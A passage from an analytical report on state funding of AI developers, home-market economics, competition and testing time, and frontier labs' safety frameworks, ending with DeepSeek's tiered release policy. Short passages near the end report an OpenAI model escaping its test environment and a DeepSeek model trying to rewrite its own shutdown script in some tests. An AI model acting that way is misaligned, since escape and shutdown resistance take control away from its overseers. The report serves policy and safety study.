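| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Founder's direct stake |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27% | Holds the money of 31 second-round investors |
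| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04% | Joined in the first round, when outside investors had to use a partnership |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | State fund that invested directly |

Liang controls DeepSeek. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports an estimate that he holds about 67.4% of the company directly and indirectly. He also owns 99% of the firm that manages the second-round partnership.

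State investors gained a little under 5% of DeepSeek from the second round, nearly all of it without voting rights. The 27% figure looks larger because it is their share of the round, and all the investors in that round together bought only about 17% of the company.

DeepSeek also had the stronger position in the negotiations. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that the company vetted investors and gave them little information, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to discuss. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The shareholding itself gives Beijing very little influence over DeepSeek, though the government can still influence the company through laws and export controls.

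The money may matter more from now on. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan and spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. At that rate, the two funding rounds would pay for about eight years of infrastructure, though spending will probably rise. The second round was large partly because the price in China of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. The company also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

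The House Homeland Security Committee argues that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep loss-making Chinese developers going. Ownership records support this for DeepSeek only from June 2026, and they don't cover subsidised computing. The argument fits Z.ai better, because KrASIA lists it, under its Chinese name Zhipu AI, among the direct investments of a company owned by Beijing's Haidian district. Both developers came within months of the leading American models, so early state investment may have helped Z.ai but was not necessary for DeepSeek.

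### Public money in other countries

US federal agencies awarded about $20.4 billion for AI from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Grants made up $15.9 billion, ordinary contracts $3.9 billion, and the rest came through more flexible agreements that agencies often use for prototypes. The Defense Department accounted for 73% of the contracts and flexible agreements. Annual awards had reached about $5.9 billion by 2024.

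These awards aren't directly comparable to China's $184 billion, because a grant pays for research while a guidance fund buys shares that it may later sell. Purchases are somewhat easier to compare. American agencies awarded about $0.8 billion in AI contracts and flexible agreements in 2024, while Beraja and colleagues report $5.6 billion a year for China. The two counts probably define AI differently, but the Chinese state seems to be the bigger customer.

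The Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science, began with a presidential order in November 2025. Eesley puts its funding at $293 million for more than 20 national challenges, equal to about 5% of federal AI awards in 2024. The president has also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.75 billion to $4 billion, a reduction 16 times as large as the Genesis funding. If Congress agreed, the net effect on research could well be negative, even if Genesis succeeded.

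The U.S. government may also become a shareholder in AI companies. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that President Trump has discussed partnerships in which the government would share the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI could transfer shares only if Congress set up a fund and decided who would manage them.

European governments have concentrated on computing. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme drove much of the increase. North America has 41 and China has 85, though these counts are a poor guide to total computing power. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The existing machines have given researchers and companies more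 computing power, but they have not produced a developer level with the American leaders.

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national AI models with public support, and planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews. It eliminated two in the first review, in January 2026, including one led by the internet company Naver. A contest like this limits the damage if officials back the wrong team at the start, though they still have to judge the results well.

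Gulf governments invest in AI through sovereign funds, which manage national wealth, often from oil. Some of that money supports American AI development. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The region's own AI infrastructure started from a low base. In 2025, Stanford HAI counted only three public or partly public AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa, excluding planned sites such as those of OpenAI's partnership with the United Arab Emirates.

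### Waste or patience

Cities created some guidance funds partly to avoid losing unspent money. According to KrASIA, which draws on the economist Lan Xiaohuan, a 2014 reform let higher authorities take back local money left unspent for more than two years, and guidance funds gave cities a quick way to use it. Beraja and colleagues found that officials created an average of 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year since then.

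Many of these funds invested in the same industries and tried to lure firms away from neighbouring cities. The 2025 rules required local governments to stop this. In January 2026 China issued its first national framework for the funds. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent waste and near-identical investments. That June the State Council published further guidance to restrain local funds (Trivium China, *Beijing moves to rein in local government investment funds*, 2026). Three sets of rules in 18 months suggest that the first two did not solve the problem.

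Duplicate investments can be useful if the firms try different methods, because the country then gets the many attempts that advocates of private capital want. But if ten cities back ten firms that copy one another, nine of the investments may achieve nothing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting firms and funds.

Public money may also displace private money. State-linked investors supplied 20% of the money in yuan-based venture funds in 2014 and 41% in 2023, according to KrASIA. Caixin Global reports that private investors complain of bureaucratic controls. But the state may have been filling a gap left by foreign money, which was once central to Chinese venture capital and has become less so.

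The strongest argument for state money is that it can fund work that takes longer than most investors will wait. E-Town put 700 million yuan into the chipmaker SMIC and joined a 16.1 billion yuan venture to establish the memory maker ChangXin. The Information reports that both chipmakers invested in DeepSeek's second round, so companies that grew with public money are now helping to finance a model developer. But after two decades of patient investment, Chinese chips still lag and the shortage persists. DeepSeek raised more money partly because Nvidia's chips had become so expensive.

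Shenzhen's fund for very young firms invests through other funds, which by April 2024 had backed nearly 1,000 start-ups. Of these, 161 were worth over $100 million and six over $1 billion. It is hard to judge how much the fund contributed to these results, because Shenzhen is one of the richest technology cities in China and many of the firms might have found money without it.

### Safety conditions on public money

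The reported conditions on Chinese funds cover industry, location, the age of firms, jobs and financial discipline. The 2026 framework, for example, bans funds from investing in listed shares or adding to hidden local debt, and regulators will link a fund's future budget to its evaluation. None of these conditions requires a firm to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Individual agreements might, but Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not disclosed the details of its second funding round.

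DeepSeek's investors could not easily impose such a condition now. Thirty-one of them have no votes, and the national AI fund's 0.39% share is far too small to win a vote. The same arrangement protects Liang from investors who want an early launch, so he largely decides whether to test for longer or release sooner.

In the United States, a presidential order of January 2025 offered companies federal land for AI data centres if they met standards for cybersecurity, clean energy and labour. Good security makes a model harder to steal, which is a narrow safety benefit. President Trump revoked the order that July. An order of December 2025 made some federal funding for states depend on their avoiding AI laws that conflict with federal policy, with exceptions that include child safety. This condition could reduce safety rules.

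Public computing may give governments more influence than a small shareholding does. A government that owns a supercomputer can require tests of every large model trained on it and refuse access to developers who don't comply. This works only if developers need the machine, and the richest ones don't. Governments can also pay for safety work directly. Eesley notes that safety research and the auditing of frontier models still lack established institutions of their own.

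### Better tests of public funding

Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that narrowly won public investment with firms that narrowly missed it. The two groups would be similar at the start, so a later difference would be good evidence that the money mattered. Researchers would also need to count the losses that governments covered and the land they gave away, or they would underestimate what the funds cost.

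The 2026 restrictions on local funds may provide another test. If AI firms' growth slows in cities that have to cut their funds sharply, but not in similar cities that cut little, public money was probably supporting growth that private investors would not have funded. If private investors replace the public money and the firms grow as before, much of that money was unnecessary.

Among frontier model developers, DeepSeek is the obvious case to watch, because it now has far more money than when it built R1. If it progresses faster than Chinese rivals with similar access to chips, that would suggest a lack of money had been holding it back. It would not show that the money had to be public, because state investors supplied only about a fifth of the two funding rounds.

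## What a large home market adds

A country with enough paying customers could support AI development with little help from investors or the state. China has more internet users than any other country, but in the first half of 2026 two of its best-known developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent more than twice their revenue on research. How much a market helps a developer depends on the number of users, what they pay and what they do.

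### Users, customers and places to try AI

A large home market can bring in revenue to pay for the next model and supply usage data that shows where the current one fails. It can also offer many places, such as factories and hospitals, to try AI in practice.

Revenue depends heavily on willingness to pay. Suppose one developer has 500 million users in its home country, of whom 1% pay $5 a month, and another has 50 million in its own, of whom 10% pay $20 a month. Both have 5 million paying customers, but the first earns $300 million a year and the second $1.2 billion. Older software cost almost nothing to supply to one more person, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power. If each user costs $1 a year to serve, the first developer loses $200 million a year, while the second has $1.15 billion left for research.

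MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language models, chatbots and video tools, had served over 236 million people by the end of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). About 1.77 million users, less than 1% of that total, paid that year, according to 李's *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (2026).

Free users are worth more to a company that can sell them something else. The 虎嗅 column *智谱AI上半年营收暴增400% 收入结构转向MaaS API 毛利率提升至24.6%* (2026) points out that Alibaba can make up for weak model sales by selling cloud services, and that Tencent's models help its advertising and games. Z.ai has no similar business to support it.

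The value of usage data depends on what people use the model for. A programmer who runs a model's code and finds that it fails gives the developer a clear signal, but even a large number of casual chats may give almost none. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, named cybersecurity and chip design as promising areas partly because people can check the results, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Users in those areas are also more likely to pay. Some progress doesn't need many users. Z.ai says extra practice tasks gave GLM-5.3 a coding task completion rate more than 50% higher than GLM-5.2's.

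The number of places to try AI depends on how many firms and public bodies a country has, how varied they are, whether they will change how they work, and what the law allows. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, one company said it had free access to the records of about 300 million patients a year. The Asia Society contributor who reported this knew of no comparable arrangement in the United States or the European Union. Such an advantage comes from China's population and data rules and does not depend on chatbot sales.

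### Many users, low prices

Chinese developers charge much less than American ones for similar models. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index. The USCC attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software, which the government tries to overcome by subsidising use. The Asia Society contributor found that text services earn little in China, but that people and businesses there pay to generate video.

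Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 30% below a forecast published by Bloomberg. *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了* (魏, 2026) says investors had underestimated the price war, but also that GLM-5.2 became popular later than expected and sales of custom installations fell. It isn't clear how much of the shortfall was due to price competition.

The Z.ai figures in the table come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and are converted at the exchange rate implied by The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. The MiniMax figures come from the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

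| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 5.0 times | 3.8 times |
| Gross profit | $38 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |

Gross profit is the revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which could pay for a new model. Z.ai spent over eight times its gross profit on research, and MiniMax spent 14 times its own. Investors covered the difference. In July, Z.ai sold shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), roughly 28 times its revenue for the previous six months.

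Sales then rose very quickly. Z.ai said its August sales of online model services were equivalent to $1.6 billion a year, and MiniMax put the figure for its whole business at over $800 million. Both figures assume that sales stay at their current level for a year. 贾 (2026), in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*, cautions that most of Z.ai's customers pay by usage, so they can leave more easily than subscribers with long contracts.

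Low prices are not universal either. Z.ai's average price for model access roughly doubled during 2026 while usage grew more than 40-fold. MiniMax also doubled its prices, and Moonshot AI charged over three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor. At the cheap end, however, Z.ai priced GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price, and MiniMax plans further cuts as its costs fall. Chinese developers can apparently charge more for models that are among the best, but have to compete on price for routine work.

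Some of the missing revenue reflects a chip shortage. According to 龙's *智谱电话会*, Z.ai restricted sales of its coding subscription in the first half of the year because it lacked computing power, and reopened them only in July. The company had fallen much further behind in sales than in capability. Its board secretary, Xiao Lei, estimated that its August sales matched Anthropic's sales 17 months earlier, while CAISI estimated that its best model in July was only about six months behind the American frontier.

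Foreign customers made up much of the difference for MiniMax, which earned about 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. The Asia Society contributor says foreign demand is driving growth and that a rising share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad, but MiniMax's foreign share fell from 71.8% in the first half of 2025 to 60.8% a year later. Its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in that time, while its foreign revenue roughly tripled. Chinese customers may be becoming more willing to pay for language models, or they may just be buying more of MiniMax's video tools.

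### Why developers give models away

Publishing a model's weights lets others run it without paying the developer, but it can still make commercial sense for a company with little revenue at home and few contacts abroad. Zhang Youyu, a Peking University researcher, told 李 that open release gives developers without a worldwide cloud business a way into foreign markets. A company that won't send its data to a server in China can run an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. Popular models also help a new developer attract staff and investors, as they did for Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

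Outsiders may also improve the model. By the end of 2025, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to reason using outputs from its own R1, and said the result outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. But Alibaba's rivals can use published improvements as easily as Alibaba can. The developer of an open model also loses much of its usage data, because it normally can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

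The developer hopes to earn money later by running the model for customers, selling subscriptions or adapting it for large companies. But cloud companies can offer the same model, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The developer's main advantages are that it knows the model best and can offer the next version first.

A 2026 survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, described by 李, shows that widespread adoption can bring in little income. American businesses spent 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, including 61% on Moonshot AI's Kimi. But open models accounted for only 4% of business spending on models, down from 6%, even as their share of tokens used rose from 11% to 19%.

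If these shares cover the same businesses, an open-model token used to cost about half as much as a closed-model one and now costs less than a fifth. The figures may leave out what companies spend on their own hardware, so the true difference could be smaller. Some of the money may also go to cloud companies instead of the Chinese developers.

Companies also publish weights for reasons other than weak home revenue. Epoch AI's data, as analysed by the USCC, contain 622 American open models up to 2025 and 337 Chinese ones. Nvidia publishes models designed to run on the chips it sells, and Chinese local governments have funded open-source AI. High revenue makes it easier for a company to give models away, but also to stop doing so. Meta had plenty of advertising revenue when it released its Llama models, but by late 2025 it was reportedly planning to keep its next one closed, partly because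 Chinese developers had learned from Llama.

### How much of "Two Loops" has been shown

The USCC's *Two Loops* paper argues that open models and factories strengthen each other in China. In one loop, developers download a model, adapt it and publish their improvements, which others build on. The other loop runs through industry:

1. A factory takes a cheap open model and adapts a small version to a task such as spotting faulty parts.
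2. Cameras and sensors record the model's successes and mistakes.
3. Engineers use these records to train a better version.
4. Factories use the better version for harder tasks, which produces more data.

If this works, China could improve its industrial AI without the most advanced chips, because small models need much less computing power. American export controls would then do little to stop it.

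The evidence for the software loop is good. Downloads and variants are easy to count, and DeepSeek's work with Qwen shows one company building on another's model.

The evidence for the industrial loop is much weaker. The paper's main factory example is a plant in Guangdong where camera data helped AI improve quality inspection. Equipment repairs fell by 20%, and the plant saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This supports the claim that a factory's data can help that factory, but it doesn't show that the data improved a product used elsewhere or that the inspection system began with an open model.

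The whole country benefits only if data or improved models move between factories, and a manufacturer has little reason to give production records to its competitors. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. The government has set up a platform for registering public data and lets companies count data as an asset in their accounts. The accounting rule might encourage companies to sell data or to hold on to it. Some robot makers publish training data, but foreign developers can use it too.

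Robotics should be one of the first industries to benefit, but the Asia Society contributor found that software and training were still the Chinese industry's main weaknesses. The robot maker Unitree does about 80% of its assembly by hand. It may be too early to see the benefit, since most Chinese robot companies are young.

The study of police contracts by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman is better evidence that data can improve a company's products, but there the government gave the data directly to the firm that used it, which a factory owner might not do.

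The paper also acknowledges that nobody has good figures on AI use in applications. Those available mostly put the United States ahead. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its Chinese data were less complete. RAND found that American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025, but neither this figure nor Microsoft's is much of a guide to AI use in factories.

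Researchers could test whether data from many Chinese factories helps an inspection model work in other factories. They would train one model with that data and another without it, then try both in factories whose data was not used to train either. If the first model did much better, they would still need to find out whether manufacturers share enough data to produce such models outside an experiment.

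### American businesses and European borders

American developers benefit from business customers who will pay for the best model available. Menlo Ventures expects businesses worldwide to spend $176.8 billion on AI in 2026. Businesses put 96% of their model spending into closed models, and most of the leading closed models are American. The United States has fewer people than China, but an American developer can sell to large companies in its own language and under familiar contract law.

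The largest American technology companies are investing as if this demand will grow. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at up to $98 billion. Part of the difference reflects China's limited access to chips rather than demand.

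The European Union is also rich, but it is harder to sell to as one market. It has 24 official languages, and although a model can answer in Polish without a separate version for Poland, a bank in Warsaw may still want a contract and technical support in Polish. The AI Act applies across the EU, but contract law, public purchasing and access to health records vary by country. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between European countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 110% on services. It inferred this from how little the countries trade with one another, so the figure includes the effects of language and habit as well as law.

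Europe's finance is divided too, and a growing company may have to raise money under several countries' rules. A European developer can still raise a lot. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That was one of Europe's largest AI investments, but about half of what Z.ai raised in July 2026.

Like many Chinese developers, Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and sells hosted services and custom installations. It has also found customers, including the bank BNP Paribas and the French armed forces, who want an alternative to American suppliers. They can run Mistral's models on their own machines and keep control of their data. Political worries about dependence have therefore given Mistral something of a home market, though it may be strongest in France, since a German ministry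 with the same worries might prefer a German supplier.

Developers in small economies can't rely on home sales. In a country of 6 million people, one in ten paying $20 a month would bring in $144 million a year. MiniMax spent twice that on research in six months. A developer in a small economy has to plan for foreign customers and laws from the start, which is expensive for a young company but means it won't have to rebuild its product later. Some Chinese founders have made a similar choice despite their large home market. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and is now based in Singapore.

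### What market size does to safety

A large market gives developers a reason to release early, because customers who start using one model may build their products around it. Z.ai is clearly under this pressure. It released four new models in eight months, and people on its August earnings call asked whether it could stay among the leaders after GLM-5.3. The pressure may have shortened its testing, but that is conjecture. Frequent releases can also be small updates that need less testing than a new model.

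Low revenue may be a bigger problem for safety than a large number of users. Several people at the Shanghai conference told the Asia Society contributor that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. This is plausible, but Chinese developers want the United States to relax its chip controls, so they have an interest in saying it. The contributor also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with government rules, so more revenue might not lead them to test more than the rules require.

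A large home market increases exposure to harm because rare failures happen more often when a model is used more. Z.ai says customers processed more than 62 trillion tokens with GLM-5.3-Flash in six days. If an average task used 10,000 tokens, that would be about 6.2 billion tasks, and a failure that happened once in 10 million tasks would have occurred about 100 times a day. Heavy use also reveals rare faults sooner. The developer can correct them in its hosted service, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

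The size of the home market matters less for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, because one person with a capable model could cause great harm and can download open weights from almost anywhere.

Foreign customers could push safety standards up. A European bank that buys access to a Chinese model might demand security tests that Chinese customers don't ask for, and the developer might then run them for all its customers. The USCC suggests that some businesses choose American models for political and security reasons, which would give Chinese developers a reason to improve. It also cites American government tests that found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Even so, many American companies have adopted Chinese models.

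Some evidence suggests that foreign customers influence who owns Chinese AI companies. According to the Asia Society contributor, firms that plan to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state because state ownership can hurt them there. Foreign customers' effect on testing is still conjecture. A foreign company that downloads free weights may never sign a contract with the developer, which leaves it no easy way to demand anything.

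Contracts would help settle this. If developers began running particular tests soon after foreign customers required them, and similar developers without those customers did not, foreign demand would probably be the cause. To measure the effect of pressure to win users, researchers would need to know when developers finished training each model and how long they tested it. They would also need to count harmful incidents per million uses, since a popular model can have more incidents in total even if it is safer.

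## Does competitive pressure shorten testing and weaken commitments?

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that competition made structural biologists work faster and less carefully. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually want to publish a new shape first. AI developers show signs of the same haste and have loosened some of their promises. But in 2026 two of the leading companies delayed models, although the delays hurt them somewhat.

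### Biologists in a hurry

Most sciences have no agreed way to score the quality of a result, but structural biologists deposit their work in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of how good each structure is. The archive also records dates, so Hill and Stein could see how long each team worked after collecting its data.

The researchers could not assign competition at random, so they used facts known before a project began to predict how much attention a protein's structure would attract, reasoning that promising proteins draw more teams. The more promising proteins did attract more competition, and teams finished those structures sooner but at lower quality.

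To check whether important proteins are harder to study well, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The quality of these scientists' work on promising proteins suffered much less, which suggests that the race to publish caused much of the problem.

Even a modest penalty for losing a race can shorten testing. In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result received about a fifth fewer citations. Suppose a finished result is worth 100 points to a team but loses a fifth of its value if a rival publishes first. If another month of checking would raise the result's value to 104, it is worth doing unless the chance of being beaten that month is above 19%. If the month would add only one point, the team should publish immediately once that chance is above 5%. Competition therefore leads teams to drop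 the checks that add the least value per month first. In AI, those could include slow searches for rare but very serious dangers.

### Lenient garages

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines private garages in New York State that test cars for illegal levels of exhaust pollution. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice.

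The study used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which may explain their leniency. New garages seemed to use lenient tests to win their first customers. This study did not assign competition at random either, so some of the difference in pass rates may come from where garages choose to open.

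Like the biologists, AI developers decide when their own work is good enough. But nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model, whereas another team can redo a poor protein structure. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's quality measures, so it is harder to tell whether faster testing was worse.

The emissions-testing garages are closer to AI in who gets hurt, since pollution and cyberattacks both harm people who bought nothing. But the garages could not compete freely on price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers, whereas AI companies can cut prices or build better models. Garages also test other people's cars, while AI developers test their own models. The garages are therefore most like outside auditors that an AI company pays and can replace. Competition between such auditors could be a problem even if competition between developers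 were not.

### Fewer days for testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing periods.

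OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Critics also complained that the company sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were practically identical. The testers' accounts are good evidence that they had less time, but they can't show how much OpenAI's own staff missed.

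Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, a document much like a system card. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A late card shows that a company put its launch ahead of its paperwork, but it does not show that the company skipped any tests.

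Since then, OpenAI's testing seems to have become broader. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), crediting a wider set of tests and more varied outside testers. That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

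The length of the final test is a worse measure of testing than it was in 2025, because a developer that checks a model throughout training may need less time at the end. A model that can attack computers can also be dangerous before release, because it might escape its test environment, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026.

### Precautions that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks account for the possibility of a careless rival with a competitor clause, which makes the developer's precautions depend on what rivals have released or are doing.

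In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it respond to less cautious rivals. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the release has changed the level of risk. It must also announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. According to AINews, a group of OpenAI's internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but top managers can overrule the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the managers to lose that power.

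The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safety standards, but it doesn't stop the decline. Suppose two companies each run ten safety checks before a release, and both have this clause. A third company releases a similar model after only four. Both could drop to five and still be more careful than the third. If the third then dropped to two, they could drop to three. The other conditions might prevent this, but they depend on OpenAI's own judgement of how much risk it is adding.

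Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that critics already thought OpenAI was lowering its standards to release models faster. The clause applies only to OpenAI's voluntary rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, such as those under the EU AI Act, and a rival's carelessness would not excuse the company from those duties.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A footnote added in 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

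Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made a bigger change by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work, but moved many of the stricter measures to its recommendations for the industry. It still planned to delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic could therefore continue development at the same level of risk if it believed a rival was ahead.

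Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says the company's use of the measures it describes might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because one company's security does much less good if others leave equally capable models unprotected.

Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with other companies' models. Under the framework it published in February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as the spread of a biological weapon. A model would not meet that definition if people could already do the same thing with another company's model. A rival's release therefore changes which of Meta's models count as critical, so the framework doesn't need a separate clause about competitors.

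### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's panel of seven outside experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry and asked Anthropic to undo the change it made in version 3.0 of its framework.

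Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This could affect how harshly they judge a change, but it matters less to the finding that the pledges became weaker, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

The companies mainly argue that a pause by one developer might achieve little or even do harm. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI argued that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less harm. Google made a similar argument about security.

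These arguments are about usefulness, but they are also convenient for the companies making them. A pledge to pause places no burden on a company until its model approaches the threshold, and the companies weakened their pledges as their models were getting close. They could also have done so because they honestly discovered that the original pledges were badly designed. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic assumed that other companies and governments would follow its example more quickly than they did.

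In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive supported the idea. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them wanted developers in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms everyone could verify, and none agreed to go first. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its report does not cover the pauses that began that August.

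### DeepSeek's moving test

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether a model is safe to release. The company had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute reviewed it in July. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek requires separate approvals to run a model for customers and to publish its weights.

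For each danger, DeepSeek's staff ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception as an example, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model that anyone can download and with the best closed models available to customers, and uses the result to place it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a tier for each danger separately, so a model could be in the lowest tier for biological weapons and the highest for cyberattacks.

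| Tier | Ability in one area of danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Comparison with fixed red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Committee approval, plus a written record showing a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

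The red lines are limits on acceptable danger, taken from a framework published by the consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) lists five, based on where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model.

All models that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without the filters it uses in its own service, because people who download the weights won't have those filters. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess one version of its V4 Pro model. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

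For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights, and it will consider releasing a model in stages. Its assessment must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty of those estimates, how much the release adds to existing risk, and the cumulative risk of releases over time. The model card for each general-purpose model should summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for the release.

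DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. Inviting outside experts is optional. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the committee as new, so it has no public record of refusing a release.

观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by the next day, and its reporters worked from a copy that people had saved on social media. DeepSeek may have removed the policy to correct it or because of the public reaction, including worries that the company would stop publishing weights. Until DeepSeek puts the policy back, outsiders can't be sure which parts still apply.

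### When a rival's release changes the result

Under this system, a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills, the best closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 70. The new model falls in L2, so DeepSeek must compare it with the red lines and get the committee's approval. If Moonshot AI then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the comparison or the approval.

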